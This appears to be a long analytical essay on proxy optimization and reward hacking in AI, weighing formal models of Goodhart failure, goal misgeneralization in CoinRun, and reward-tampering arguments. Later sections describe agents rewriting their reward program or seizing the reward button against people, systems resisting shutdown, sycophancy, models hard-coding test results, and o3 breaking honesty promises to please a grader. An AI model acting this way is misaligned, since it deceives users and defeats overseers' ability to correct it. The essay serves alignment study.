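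The best possible state has every feature at 5, for a total of 20. Maximizing the proxy puts revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two features at 0, for a total of 14.1. A proxy with only one feature would end at 10, and one with three would end at about 17.3. Each feature that the designers add therefore improves the outcome, which fits the metric-based account, although only the complete goal reaches 20. Ending at 14.1 is a loss for a service that starts with a total of 18, but a gain for one that starts at 12.

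The paper's main theorem is much more alarming. For any level of the goal, however terrible, optimizing any proxy that omits at least one feature will eventually push the goal below that level if an omitted feature has a low enough floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem requires *compactness*, meaning that for every level u, the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and have a goal value of at least u must be closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad.

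Diminishing returns tend to produce this condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of a feature as the gain toward the goal from a small increase in the feature, divided by the resources that increase uses. If each feature's sensitivity falls toward zero as the feature grows, compactness follows under some further assumptions, for example that the goal and the resource use are both sums with a separate term for each feature. An optimizer that keeps raising the same few features then gains less and less toward the goal from the resources it takes from the rest.

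They present the recommender as an instance of this theorem, but it doesn't quite fit. Squaring a negative number gives a positive one, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. The optimizer therefore stops at zero, and the goal's final value is never below 14.1, however low the floors are.

### Two features, worked through

The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a smaller example. The two features are x, say happiness, and y, say beauty. The goal is x + y. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Neither feature can go below 0, and the possible states satisfy

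2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best state has x = y ≈ 3.32, where the goal is about 6.64. The proxy is highest when y = 0, which leaves 2ˣ = 19, so x and the goal are both about 4.25.

Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), which uses 8 + 8 = 16 of the 20 units available. The model doesn't specify the optimizer's path, so assume the optimizer first uses the 4 spare units and only then reduces beauty to increase happiness.

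| State (x, y) | Resources used | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 16 | 3 | 6 |
| (3.58, 3) | 20 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| (4, 2) | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| (4.25, 0) | 20 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The goal improves while there are spare resources. After that, every gain in happiness (x) reduces beauty (y), and the loss per unit gained keeps growing. At (3.58, 3), a small gain in x lowers y by 1.5 times as much. The ratio rises to 4 at (4, 2) and 19 just before the end. The proxy rises throughout because it leaves out the loss of beauty.

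This path shows both overoptimization and a decline. If the world instead starts at (2, 2), the goal is 4. Using up the spare resources raises it to 6 at (4, 2), and the trades that follow lower it to 4.25. This is also overoptimization, since the goal peaks and then falls, but the world ends slightly better than it began. The two cases have the same goal, proxy and limits, and differ only in their starting point.

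The example also illustrates the main theorem. If beauty could fall to −10 instead of stopping at 0, the optimizer would lower it to −10 to gain less than 0.1 in happiness. The goal's final value would be about −5.7, and lowering the floor further could make it arbitrarily low.

### When omission leads to a shortfall or a decline

Neth thinks compactness doesn't explain these failures, for two reasons. One is that compactness is too weak, because the theorem guarantees a bad result only if some floor is low enough, and in the real world it may not be. The case that starts at (2, 2) satisfies compactness, but the floor stops the damage before the goal falls below its starting value.

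Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any goal with a worst possible value. Suppose we replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This goal ranks all states as before, so from (3, 3) it still rises, peaks and ends below its start. But compactness now fails, because every state has a goal value above 0, even those with features at minus a million, so the set of states with a value of at least 0 is unbounded. Neth argues that a proxy can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

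He proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every possible state that is best for the goal, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. Optimizing the proxy pushes every omitted feature to its floor, so under Minimal Balance the result always falls short of a best state.

*Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature starts above its floor and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the starting state. Optimizing the proxy must then leave the goal value lower than at the start. In the example, the best state with no beauty has a goal value of 4.25, so Actual Balance holds when the starting state is (3, 3), where the goal value is 6, and fails when it is (2, 2), where the goal value is 4. Minimal Balance holds in both cases. Neither condition implies overoptimization, because the goal value could fall from the first step.

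Even Minimal Balance doesn't always hold. In another of Neth's examples, the goal is x + 2y, the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y. A unit of y uses the same resources as a unit of x but adds twice as much to the goal, so the best plan is to put everything into y. Optimizing the proxy drives x to its minimum, but this loses nothing. An incomplete proxy guarantees a shortfall only if the omitted feature is worth some of the resources.

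Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing features to people who bargain over a fixed supply. The proxy represents only some of them, and a good settlement wouldn't leave all the others with nothing. To defend Actual Balance, he imagines a university department that uses its number of publications as a proxy for research success. The department might reasonably accept slightly less significant papers in exchange for many more papers. But if the papers had no significance, no number of them would make the department as successful as it is now.

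The argument depends mostly on these conditions. Optimization takes the omitted features to their floors, and under Actual Balance all such states are worse than the present one, so the decline follows directly. Whether a proxy will do harm in a particular case therefore depends on whether Actual Balance holds in that case, which we can't determine by mathematics.

For machine learning, the answer depends on what we count as the start. A network with random parameters produces gibberish, so training could improve it greatly even if the resulting system lacked everything the loss leaves out. Actual Balance is much more plausible when developers fine-tune a chatbot that already works well, or replace a chronological feed with a ranked one, because they have more to lose. The argument for a decline is therefore stronger late in training than at the beginning.

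Neth also defines two measures of the damage. The *ideal proxy loss* is the best attainable goal value minus the value after optimizing the proxy, which is about 2.4 in the example. Measuring beauty and optimizing the full goal would be worthwhile if doing so used up less value than that. The *actual proxy loss* is the starting goal value minus the value after optimizing the proxy. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2), where optimizing the proxy is better than doing nothing.

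Finally, the theorems describe the long-run result of optimization that never stops, but they don't show how soon the harm begins. Neth acknowledges this and cautions against assuming that it will begin only after we die.

### Changing the proxy, or stopping in time

The theorems also assume that the proxy stays the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell drop this assumption. They also consider another remedy, forbidding the optimizer to change the omitted features. From (3, 3), the optimizer could then go only as far as (3.58, 3), the peak of the path in the table. With the omitted features constant, any gain in a suitable proxy is an equal gain in the goal. They concede that it is hard to keep a large and unknown set of features constant.

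Designers who can update the proxy still need some assurance about what the optimizer does between updates. In the worst case, it wrecks an omitted feature for a tiny gain in an included one, and the safest policy is to switch it off at once and gain nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient optimizer, which lowers a feature only if this helps to raise the proxy. Optimizing a proxy built from the most sensitive features then improves the goal as long as the state doesn't move far. The optimizer must be slow enough for the designers to replace the proxy before it becomes unreliable.

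Combining the two remedies gives a stronger result, in which the state converges to the best one possible. At each step, the designers build a proxy from the most and the least sensitive features and hold the others constant. The optimizer then moves resources from where they do little good to where they do a lot.

Neth agrees that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent failure, but doesn't accept the full procedure. The procedure puts different features into the proxy at different times, so the designers must be able to measure every feature. They must also measure the goal to find the sensitivities. People use proxies because they can't measure these things. Optimizing several proxies together has a similar weakness, since all of them can omit the same feature.

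He is more favorable to a modest alternative that he calls "chill optimization", in which designers choose the best available proxy, optimize it until things start getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether the goal is rising or falling. This doesn't guarantee the best result, or even an improvement, since things may get worse immediately, but it can work very well. From (3, 3), stopping at the peak gives 6.58, which is 0.06 below the best attainable value.

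The peak is hard to notice because harm to features that nobody measures may be invisible or come late, and things can get worse for reasons unrelated to the optimizer. An AI system might also resist being switched off, although Neth considers this problem easier than constructing the right proxy for every state. He regards stopping early as a plausible remedy but concludes that proxy failure remains a robust problem.

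Both sides of the dispute can use these results. A sequence of good proxies can do what no fixed incomplete proxy can, which supports the view that better metrics help. But finding the next good proxy requires information about the goal itself, which is scarce in the cases that matter most.

### An agent with limited effort

Reward hacking occurs when a system gets high reward through behavior that doesn't serve the goal. Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that it is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", whatever the training method.

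They start from four axioms that they think no alignment researcher should deny. First, the quality of an output has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity; call the number of dimensions N. Second, the evaluation covers only K of them, where K is smaller than N. Third, the agent (the AI system) responds to the evaluation. Fourth, the agent has a finite budget of effort, such as computation. A fifth axiom, about tools, comes later.

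The proof uses more than these axioms. Wang and Huang assume that effort eᵢ on dimension i produces quality gᵢ(eᵢ) in that dimension and no other, with diminishing returns. The goal is a weighted sum of the qualities, in which dimension i has weight wᵢ. The agent behaves as if it were maximizing a similar sum with different weights:

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that the evaluation covers
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that it doesn't cover

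Here rᵢ is the reward for quality in a covered dimension. The evaluation weight λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation drives the agent's behavior, and 1 − λ is how much the agent has taken on the goal itself.

Under Proposition 1, the agent never puts more effort into an uncovered dimension than the best allocation would, and the goal ends below its best attainable value. The ratio of the agent's weight to the goal's weight is 1 − λ for every uncovered dimension and higher for every covered one, because the reward adds weight there. The agent therefore undervalues the uncovered dimensions relative to the goal, and with a fixed budget it shifts effort away from them.

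Wang and Huang credit this idea to Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), whose *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* studied employees with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Paying for measurable results draws effort away from the other tasks, as when a teacher paid by test scores neglects what the test leaves out. Wang and Huang say their own contribution is to apply this to AI, where designers can inspect the reward model and, they argue, calculate the distortion in advance.

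### How large is the loss?

In the simplest case, two dimensions are equally valuable, the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the total effort budget is 1. The evaluation covers only the first dimension, and all the weights w and r are 1. The best plan splits the effort evenly, for a goal value of √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.414.

With λ = 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 and 0.5. Under square-root production, it divides effort in proportion to the squares of its weights, so the shares are 80% and 20%. The goal value is √0.8 + √0.2 ≈ 1.342, about 5% below the best. The uncovered dimension gets less than half the effort it should, but the loss is small because the first units of effort are the most productive.

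| Evaluation weight λ | Effort on the covered dimension | Loss of goal value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 23% |

As λ approaches 1, the loss approaches 29%. So the proposition determines the sign of the loss but not its size. An engineer could ignore a loss of 0.1%, which may well be smaller than the error in measuring the goal. The term "structural equilibrium" accurately describes all three rows, but it makes the loss in the first row sound much worse than it is.

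The loss in Proposition 1 is also only a shortfall relative to perfect evaluation. With λ fixed, a larger budget always helps, since four times the effort doubles the quality in both dimensions. At λ = 0.5, this raises the goal value from 1.34 to 2.68, far above what perfect evaluation could achieve with the smaller budget. To account for a decline as systems become more capable, Wang and Huang conjecture that, beyond some level of capability, an agent does better by making its outputs harder to evaluate than by improving them, and that the goal value could then fall. They say they haven't proved this.

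Training results also suggest that the quality of an incomplete evaluation matters. In the medical runs of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), scores on an outside health benchmark peaked and then slipped when a weak model graded the answers, but kept improving until training ended under a stronger grader.

Even if incomplete evaluation makes some distortion unavoidable, weaker incentives can reduce it. Holmstrom and Milgrom use their model to explain why employers who have good, objective measures of output may still pay fixed wages when strong incentives would distort the work. In Wang and Huang's model, this corresponds to reducing λ, which cuts the loss from 5% to 0.1% without adding anything to the evaluation. The parallel is imperfect because a model can't learn from a reward that is the same for every output, but developers can still train less hard on a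 reward they don't trust.

But a low λ helps only if something else directs the system toward the goal. An employee may care about doing the job well. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that an artificial agent has no inherent values, only the objectives that people program, and nobody can specify those completely. Wang and Huang propose to estimate λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation. This comparison measures how much evaluation changes the system's behavior, but not whether its behavior without evaluation serves the goal, which the formula assumes.

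### Predicting which dimensions suffer

Wang and Huang define a *distortion index* for each dimension, Dᵢ, as the agent's weight divided by the weight in the goal. It is meant to show developers, before release, which qualities a system will overdo and which it will neglect. If human raters have trouble telling an unwelcome truth from a pleasing falsehood, the reward model trained on their ratings will give too much weight to user satisfaction compared with accuracy, and the index predicts sycophancy, or flattering the user. If longer answers get higher scores but the designers value brevity, it predicts padding. Researchers already knew about both failures, so accommodating them is weaker evidence for the index than predicting them in advance would have been.

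Wang and Huang also misinterpret the index. They claim that if all dimensions have the same production function, a covered dimension gets too much effort exactly when its index is above 1. In the worked case with λ = 0.5, the covered dimension has an index of 1, so by this rule it should get the right amount of effort, which is 50%, but it gets 80%. If we halve its reward weight, its index falls to 0.75 and the rule implies it gets less than 50%, but it still gets 69%. With a fixed budget, a dimension gains or loses effort according to how its index compares with the others, not with 1. The index is still useful for ranking equally valuable dimensions with the same production function, because a higher index means more effort.

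To calculate the index, developers also need the goal's weights, which Wang and Huang would get from experts or user studies. If the experts overlook a dimension, the calculation will omit it too.

### Agents with many tools

The fifth axiom concerns AI agents that use tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. Some pairs of tools add another, such as whether the output of one is a suitable input for the other. If a fraction α of the pairs do so, then T tools give at least

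N(T) ≥ T + α × T(T − 1)/2

dimensions. With α = 1, ten tools give 55 dimensions and a hundred give 5,050. If the developers can afford to evaluate five dimensions per tool, their coverage drops from 91% to 10%. In general, coverage tends to zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, and Wang and Huang consider such spending unsustainable. This part follows from the axiom.

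They then conclude that reward hacking gets worse "without bound", reasoning that distortion increases as coverage falls. They cite Proposition 1 for this, but it doesn't prove the claim, which can be false in their own model. With a large number of equally valuable dimensions, λ = 0.5, and the same square-root production and reward weights as before, the loss is greatest, at 5.7%, when the evaluation covers a third of the dimensions. It falls to 3.5% at 10% coverage and 0.5% at 1%. At very low coverage, the evaluation draws little effort away from the other dimensions, so the agent follows the part of the goal it has taken on.

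The conclusion does hold under other assumptions. The loss would approach 100% as coverage vanished if λ were 1, so that the agent optimized only for the evaluation, or if the designers kept the total reward constant and concentrated it on ever fewer of the dimensions. Either assumption may be realistic for some systems. But Wang and Huang's proposition requires λ to be below 1 and places no condition on how the rewards change as designers add tools. Their advice to extend the evaluation whenever one adds tools is still sensible.

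Wang and Huang argue that training a single reward model to judge everything an agent does from start to finish would not avoid the problem, because such a model outputs one number and so covers only one dimension. This confuses how many numbers an evaluator outputs with how many qualities affect them. The goal in their model is also a single number, a weighted sum of all N qualities, and an agent rewarded with exactly that number would have no reason to distort anything. A single score is therefore enough if it depends on every quality in the right proportion. The scores from real reward models probably depend a little on many qualities and on some in the wrong proportion, which is quite different from measuring K of them perfectly and the rest not at all.

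Neth notes that a proxy could include every feature but weight them wrongly, a case his theorems don't cover. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model doesn't cover it either. For such proxies, the theorem of Skalse and colleagues still shows that some change will raise the proxy and lower the goal, but it doesn't imply that optimization will drive any feature to its minimum.

### Does effort on one quality help the others?

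Wang and Huang's production functions are *separable*, meaning that effort on one dimension has no effect on any other. This is a strong assumption about neural networks. A model that learns to reason carefully because its developers reward correct answers may also become clearer and more consistent. Wang and Huang say that such spillovers reduce the distortion but can't eliminate it as long as some uncovered dimension is imperfectly correlated with the covered ones.

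Spillovers between dimensions can eliminate the distortion completely, contrary to what Wang and Huang say. In the two-dimensional case, if λ stays at 0.5 but each unit of effort on the covered dimension also counts as a quarter of a unit on the other, the agent now puts all its effort into the covered dimension, while the best plan would put about 76% there. The loss falls from 5% to 1.8%. If each unit counts as half a unit on the other dimension, the best plan also puts everything into the covered dimension, so the loss is zero. The two qualities are still distinct, since effort on the second improves it without improving the first.

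Spillovers can also do harm. Padding an answer makes it less concise, and flattering a user can make an answer less accurate. In a separable model, a neglected quality suffers only because effort goes elsewhere. The model therefore leaves out some of the failures that worry people most, along with much of what makes training on imperfect measures work. It could overestimate or underestimate the loss, depending on the task.

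Only experiments can show which is more common, and they have not yet been done for the distortion index. Wang and Huang leave empirical tests to future work. Nadaf (2026) includes a distortion index in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining the inside of reward models, and credits Wang and Huang with the idea. But Nadaf's index measures something different, namely how poorly a set of test examples covers each dimension. A high value therefore indicates neglect, whereas in Wang and Huang's version a low value does.

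Nadaf ran other parts of the library on two real reward models and lists validating the index as future work. The proposed test would leave one quality out of the evaluation used to build a reward model, calculate the index, and then train a language model on that reward. If the index works, it should predict before training starts which quality will get worse.

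## The case that learning departs from its objective even when the metric is right

Another argument for the structural account is that a trained system will depart from even a perfect metric, whereas the models of incomplete evaluation imply that a complete proxy would solve the problem. In one version of the argument, the cause is ordinary statistical error. In another, the system learns the wrong goal from correct rewards, or pursues the reward signal instead of what the signal measures.

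### Three sources of error

Maier and colleagues use the term *Objective Satisfaction Assumption* for the common belief that training produces a model with the lowest possible average loss over all the situations where it will be used. They consider this belief false in any realistic training run.

Let L(f) be the average loss of a model f in use. The argument compares four models:

- f* is the best of all possible models.
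- f_class is the best model that the chosen design can represent.
- f_train is the model of that design with the lowest loss on the training data.
- f̂ is the model that training actually delivers.

The gap between the delivered model and the best possible one then splits into three parts:

L(f̂) − L(f*) = [L(f̂) − L(f_train)] + [L(f_train) − L(f_class)] + [L(f_class) − L(f*)]

From left to right, the brackets are the *optimization error*, the *estimation error* and the *approximation error*.

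For example, suppose a model has to predict the area of a square tile from its side length. Half of all tiles have sides of length 1 and half of length 2, so the areas are 1 and 4. The loss is the squared error. The model can only multiply the side length by a number θ, and the training set happens to contain only large tiles.

No value of θ gets both sizes right. The best value, 1.8, gives an average loss of 0.4, which is the approximation error. On the large tiles alone, the best value is 2, which gives an average loss of 0.5 over all tiles, so the unrepresentative sample adds an estimation error of 0.1. If training starts at θ = 0 and runs out of time at θ = 1.5, the average loss is 0.625, so stopping early adds an optimization error of 0.125.

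Maier and colleagues treat all three errors as zero or positive, but the optimization error can be negative. If training stops at 1.8 instead of at 1.5, where the training loss is lowest, the average loss is 0.4 rather than 0.5. Their main claim still holds, since the model is still worse than a perfect one, but the correction matters more for their proposed remedy.

### Errors that don't grow, and one that can

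All three errors can add to a shortfall, but two of them give no reason to expect more optimization to weaken the relation between proxy and goal. Approximation error depends on the model's design and stays the same however long training lasts, and optimization error normally shrinks as training continues.

Estimation error is different, because it makes the training loss a proxy for the loss in use. The tile example shows what can follow:

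| θ | Loss on training tiles | Average loss on all tiles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 8.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 1.8 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The training loss falls throughout, while the loss on all tiles falls by 8.1 points until θ = 1.8 and then rises by 0.1. This is mild overoptimization. The rise stops at θ = 2 because the training loss is zero there.

Overfitting, the best-understood problem related to Goodhart failure, often follows the same course. To reduce it, developers can collect more data, since an equal number of small tiles would move the minimum of the training loss to 1.8. They can also penalize large parameters, or set some examples aside and stop training when the loss on those examples begins to rise.

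Making the model much larger often helps too, which is surprising if one thinks overfitting comes from a model being too flexible. A curve with ten adjustable parameters may have to swing wildly between ten data points to pass through them all, while a curve with ten thousand can do so and stay smooth.

These remedies are evidence that optimizing a limited measure need not end badly. In most of them, developers keep the same loss and change the data, the stopping point or the size of the model. But the analogy is only partial, because examples set aside for checking come with correct answers, which give developers an independent estimate of the goal. Nobody has such answers for everything people mean by a helpful chatbot.

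The examples must also come from the right source. If the developers set aside some of the large tiles, the loss on those tiles keeps falling until θ reaches 2, so the developers get no warning.

### From errors to a limit on optimization

Maier and colleagues argue for a limit on optimization by combining these errors with designers' inability to specify fully what they want. Whether strong optimization of the resulting proxy does harm depends on whether the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal has a heavier tail than the goal. Because nobody can write the goal down mathematically, nobody can compare the tails in advance or find the point where further optimization starts to do harm.

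The last step is about general-purpose AI systems that act on their own. A system can achieve almost any objective more easily if it keeps running, gains resources and avoids correction, an idea known as *instrumental convergence*. Maier and colleagues therefore expect that a severe Goodhart failure in such a system would mean humans losing control of it, perhaps irreversibly. They conclude that developers need a "principled limit" on optimization. Developers could stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the model's capacity so that it can't be optimized beyond a certain point.

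The argument is weakest where it infers danger from ignorance, because being unable to measure the discrepancy's extreme values doesn't show that they are common. Maier and colleagues do give a reason to expect that they are: the discrepancy can grow in any of the many respects that the proxy leaves open. This makes harm plausible, but it doesn't show how likely harm is or how soon it would come.

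Not knowing where the harm begins also makes the limit hard to set, because developers can't tell whether a given limit is far too strict or takes effect too late. A very low limit might still be sensible if the alternative were an irreversible disaster, but then the argument for it would depend on how bad the disaster would be and very little on the three-part error formula.

Both forms of the limit increase one of the three errors. Stopping early leaves some optimization error, and a smaller model has more approximation error, so these two errors can't be what makes strongly optimized systems dangerous. The argument depends on estimation error and on the designers' failure to specify what they want. Since larger models sometimes overfit less, capping capacity could make estimation error worse.

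### The coin at the end of the level

Estimation error that is small on average can still matter a great deal if two rules fit the training data but lead to very different behavior outside it. The system may then learn the wrong rule, which is called *misgeneralization*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provides the standard demonstration.

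The researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives a reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The trained agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

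The reward was correct throughout, but on the training levels, rewarding the agent for reaching the wall would have produced the same rewards, so nothing in training favored the coin over the wall. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn whichever rule is easier, and "move right" appears to be easier than "find the coin".

They also found that the failure depends on the training levels. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of them, the agent went for the coin much more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. Mazes required more variation. An agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner kept relying on that location until the cheese's position varied over quite a large region.

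*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) helps to explain why rare exceptions may not be enough. It proves that training for average reward, the usual standard, can lead to misgeneralization when the exceptions are rare enough. Suppose the cheese is somewhere other than the corner in one maze out of a hundred. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most 1% of the attainable reward on average, so it is almost optimal by that standard.

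The paper also proves that training is robust if it minimizes the largest *regret* in any maze instead of maximizing average reward. Regret is the difference between the best attainable reward in a maze and the reward the agent gets. A single maze with the cheese elsewhere is then enough to reveal the agent's failure. In practice, an adversarial program looks for mazes where the agent does badly and adds them to the training, but it can find the problem only if the designers have allowed the cheese to move.

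*CoinRun* (2023) describes another remedy, in which an agent kept learning on levels where the coin was in a different place, without rewards there. The paper reports that the agent generalized correctly to the coin.

On a metric-based reading of these results, the proxy in CoinRun was the reward as measured on a particular set of levels, and it was defective because it didn't distinguish a coin from a wall. Changing 2% of the levels largely repaired it. On a structural reading, the coin is one of countless features that might occur together in training but separately later, and no finite set of levels separates them all. Both readings are reasonable, but the experiments directly support only the first, because they show designers fixing a misgeneralization they already knew about.

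Neither reading makes CoinRun a standard Goodhart failure. The agent failed because the researchers moved the coin, and no increase in optimization pressure was needed. The closest of Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms is extremal failure, but in that mechanism the optimization itself pushes the system outside the range where the metric tracked the goal.

The rules that agents learn do at least follow a pattern. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek colored shapes in mazes, most of them first on one target and then on another. They then offered the agents pairs of objects, including many the agents had never seen. A simple scoring of the objects predicted an agent's more frequent choice in 90% of the pairs not used for fitting.

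The goals that the agents learned in the first stage still affected their choices after the second. Shape usually mattered more than color, although a maze agent trained on yellow lines in Langosco and colleagues' experiments chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. If such predictions worked for larger systems, developers could look for likely misgeneralizations before they happened.

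Language models show the same basic failure. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models learned to choose by position, and their behavior also shifted on kinds of data not used in training. The paper measures how often a model's written reasoning supports the correct answer while it picks the rewarded letter.

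### When the reward itself is the rule

In CoinRun, the coin always appeared with the wall during training, so an agent could learn to seek either one. Success in every reinforcement-learning task comes with reward, so a system might similarly learn to seek the reward signal itself, even by interfering with whatever produces it.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the reward the designers intend from the reward the agent observes. An agent can raise the observed reward by changing the program that computes it or by corrupting the information the program receives. In their running example, the agent pushes objects into a goal area, where it gains one point for each diamond and loses one for each rock.

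Suppose an agent can bring in one diamond and three rocks. The best honest plan is to bring in only the diamond, for a reward of 1. If the agent could rewrite the program so that rocks also counted as +1, it would get 4 by bringing in everything. An agent that chooses its actions to maximize observed reward therefore has an incentive to rewrite it.

The analysis assumes that the agent acts in discrete steps, freely chooses actions to maximize the total reward it observes, and acts in the same world where the reward is computed, as a robot does if it can reach its own control computer. It also assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Everitt and colleagues noted that most agents at the time could not seriously tamper with their reward.

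Everitt, Kumar and Hutter don't think tampering is inevitable. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, they recommend *current-RF optimization*, in which the agent judges every plan by the reward function it has now. Under that function, rewriting the program and bringing in all four objects is worth 1 − 3 = −2, so the agent chooses the honest plan. This removes the motive for changing the function. Removing the motive for corrupting its input takes further design principles, and they argue that a suitable combination removes both motives, however capable the agent becomes.

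Their result fits neither account very well. The designers keep the reward function and change how the agent uses it, so the fault was in the learner, but better design can remove it.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, are more pessimistic. If a robot's owner presses a reward button whenever the robot puts trash in the bin, two hypotheses fit everything the robot has observed: reward comes from putting trash in the bin, or reward comes from the button. No observation can refute the second, because the robot learns about the owner's satisfaction only through the reward signal. A robot that plans ahead can test both hypotheses by pressing the button itself. If the reward arrives, controlling the button looks like the best plan.

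Cohen and colleagues rely on six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent:

1. It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on the result.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that the signal itself is the goal.
4. It can test the two hypotheses against each other at little cost.
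5. If it has a rich enough choice of actions, it can probably find a way to do anything that theory doesn't rule out, including taking control of its reward.
6. It can defeat less capable opponents, such as people who try to stop it.

Some systems don't satisfy all of these assumptions. The third may fail for a program that has only ever seen chess positions, because it has little reason to consider hypotheses about computer memory. The fourth may fail for an agent that cares only about the next few minutes, because it would lose much of what it values by using that time for an experiment. The argument is most plausible for agents that plan far ahead and act in the physical world.

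### Do trained systems pursue reward?

Both versions of the argument start with an agent that tries to maximize its reward. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that training does not normally produce such an agent. His argument covers policy-gradient methods, which make the actions that led to high reward more likely.

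Turner calls a system a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. In his view, reward strengthens the computations that came before it rather than specifying what the system should value. When a robot is rewarded for putting trash in a bin, those computations are mostly about trash and bins, so it becomes more inclined to deal with trash. The robot may later work out that pressing a button would also bring reward. But its training hasn't given it the goal of pressing the button, and doing so would change it into a robot that no longer puts trash away.

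Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that seek reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who care about food and friends. Training that selects for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favors seeking red objects as much as seeking reward.

Turner's argument is a problem for the metric-based account, which expects a better metric to produce a system that serves the goal. If it is right, even a perfect reward guarantees only that the system behaves well in training, as it did in CoinRun. The argument is also a problem for structural arguments that treat the trained system as an optimizer of its proxy, because a robot whose goal concerns trash rather than reward has no reason to exploit differences between the two.

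But much of the structural account still holds, because training optimizes the proxy whatever aims the trained system has. The tile program has none, and it still overfits. Turner makes a similar distinction in a later, undated essay. He agrees that language models often find unintended solutions, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program, but he calls this *specification gaming* and says his argument was never about it.

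Other critics question how many learning systems the argument covers. An online discussion, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, mentions the writer gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner accepts that some theoretical agents would optimize reward, and thinks the key factor is probably how much a system searches through possible plans as it acts.

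Some tasks also seem to require reward-seeking. For example, an agent might have to play a long series of unfamiliar video games, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, it must work out what produces reward in each new game and then do more of it. An agent trained on many such tasks could learn to seek reward in every situation. This example shows that reward-seeking can be a useful general skill, but not that the agent would prefer the reward signal to success in the game.

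Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. He had assumed that a system would develop other aims before it learned what reward was. But language models learn about reward and reinforcement learning from text before anyone trains them on rewards, so that training can strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer spontaneously. To prove him wrong, a system would have to choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied situations, and also try to influence the reward signal. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model toward altering its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

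### A test on a language model

When the reward is right, a system that seeks reward behaves like one that does what its developers intend, so reward-seeking is hard to test for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the *grader*, the automated process that scores the model's outputs, rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents claimed the reverse.

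The copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. For a version from earlier in training, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 40% of the time, and the other copy 24%. For a version from late in training, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

During training, the model's tendency to follow the grader rose on average across 14 evaluations, though by varying amounts. Its preferences between users and developers changed comparatively little in coding-style tests that set the two against each other without mentioning the grader. A model that had simply become more suggestible would have followed any authority more closely.

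This is the best evidence here for the structural case, because the departure from what the developers wanted grew with more training, which CoinRun did not show. But the evidence comes from a single training run, on models that had been given false beliefs and no safety training. It also doesn't contradict Turner's prediction. The late model broke a promise to finish its task, whereas Turner's reward optimizer would give up the task for the reward and try to influence the reward signal. The result does weaken his original picture of training, in which thoughts about reward play little part.

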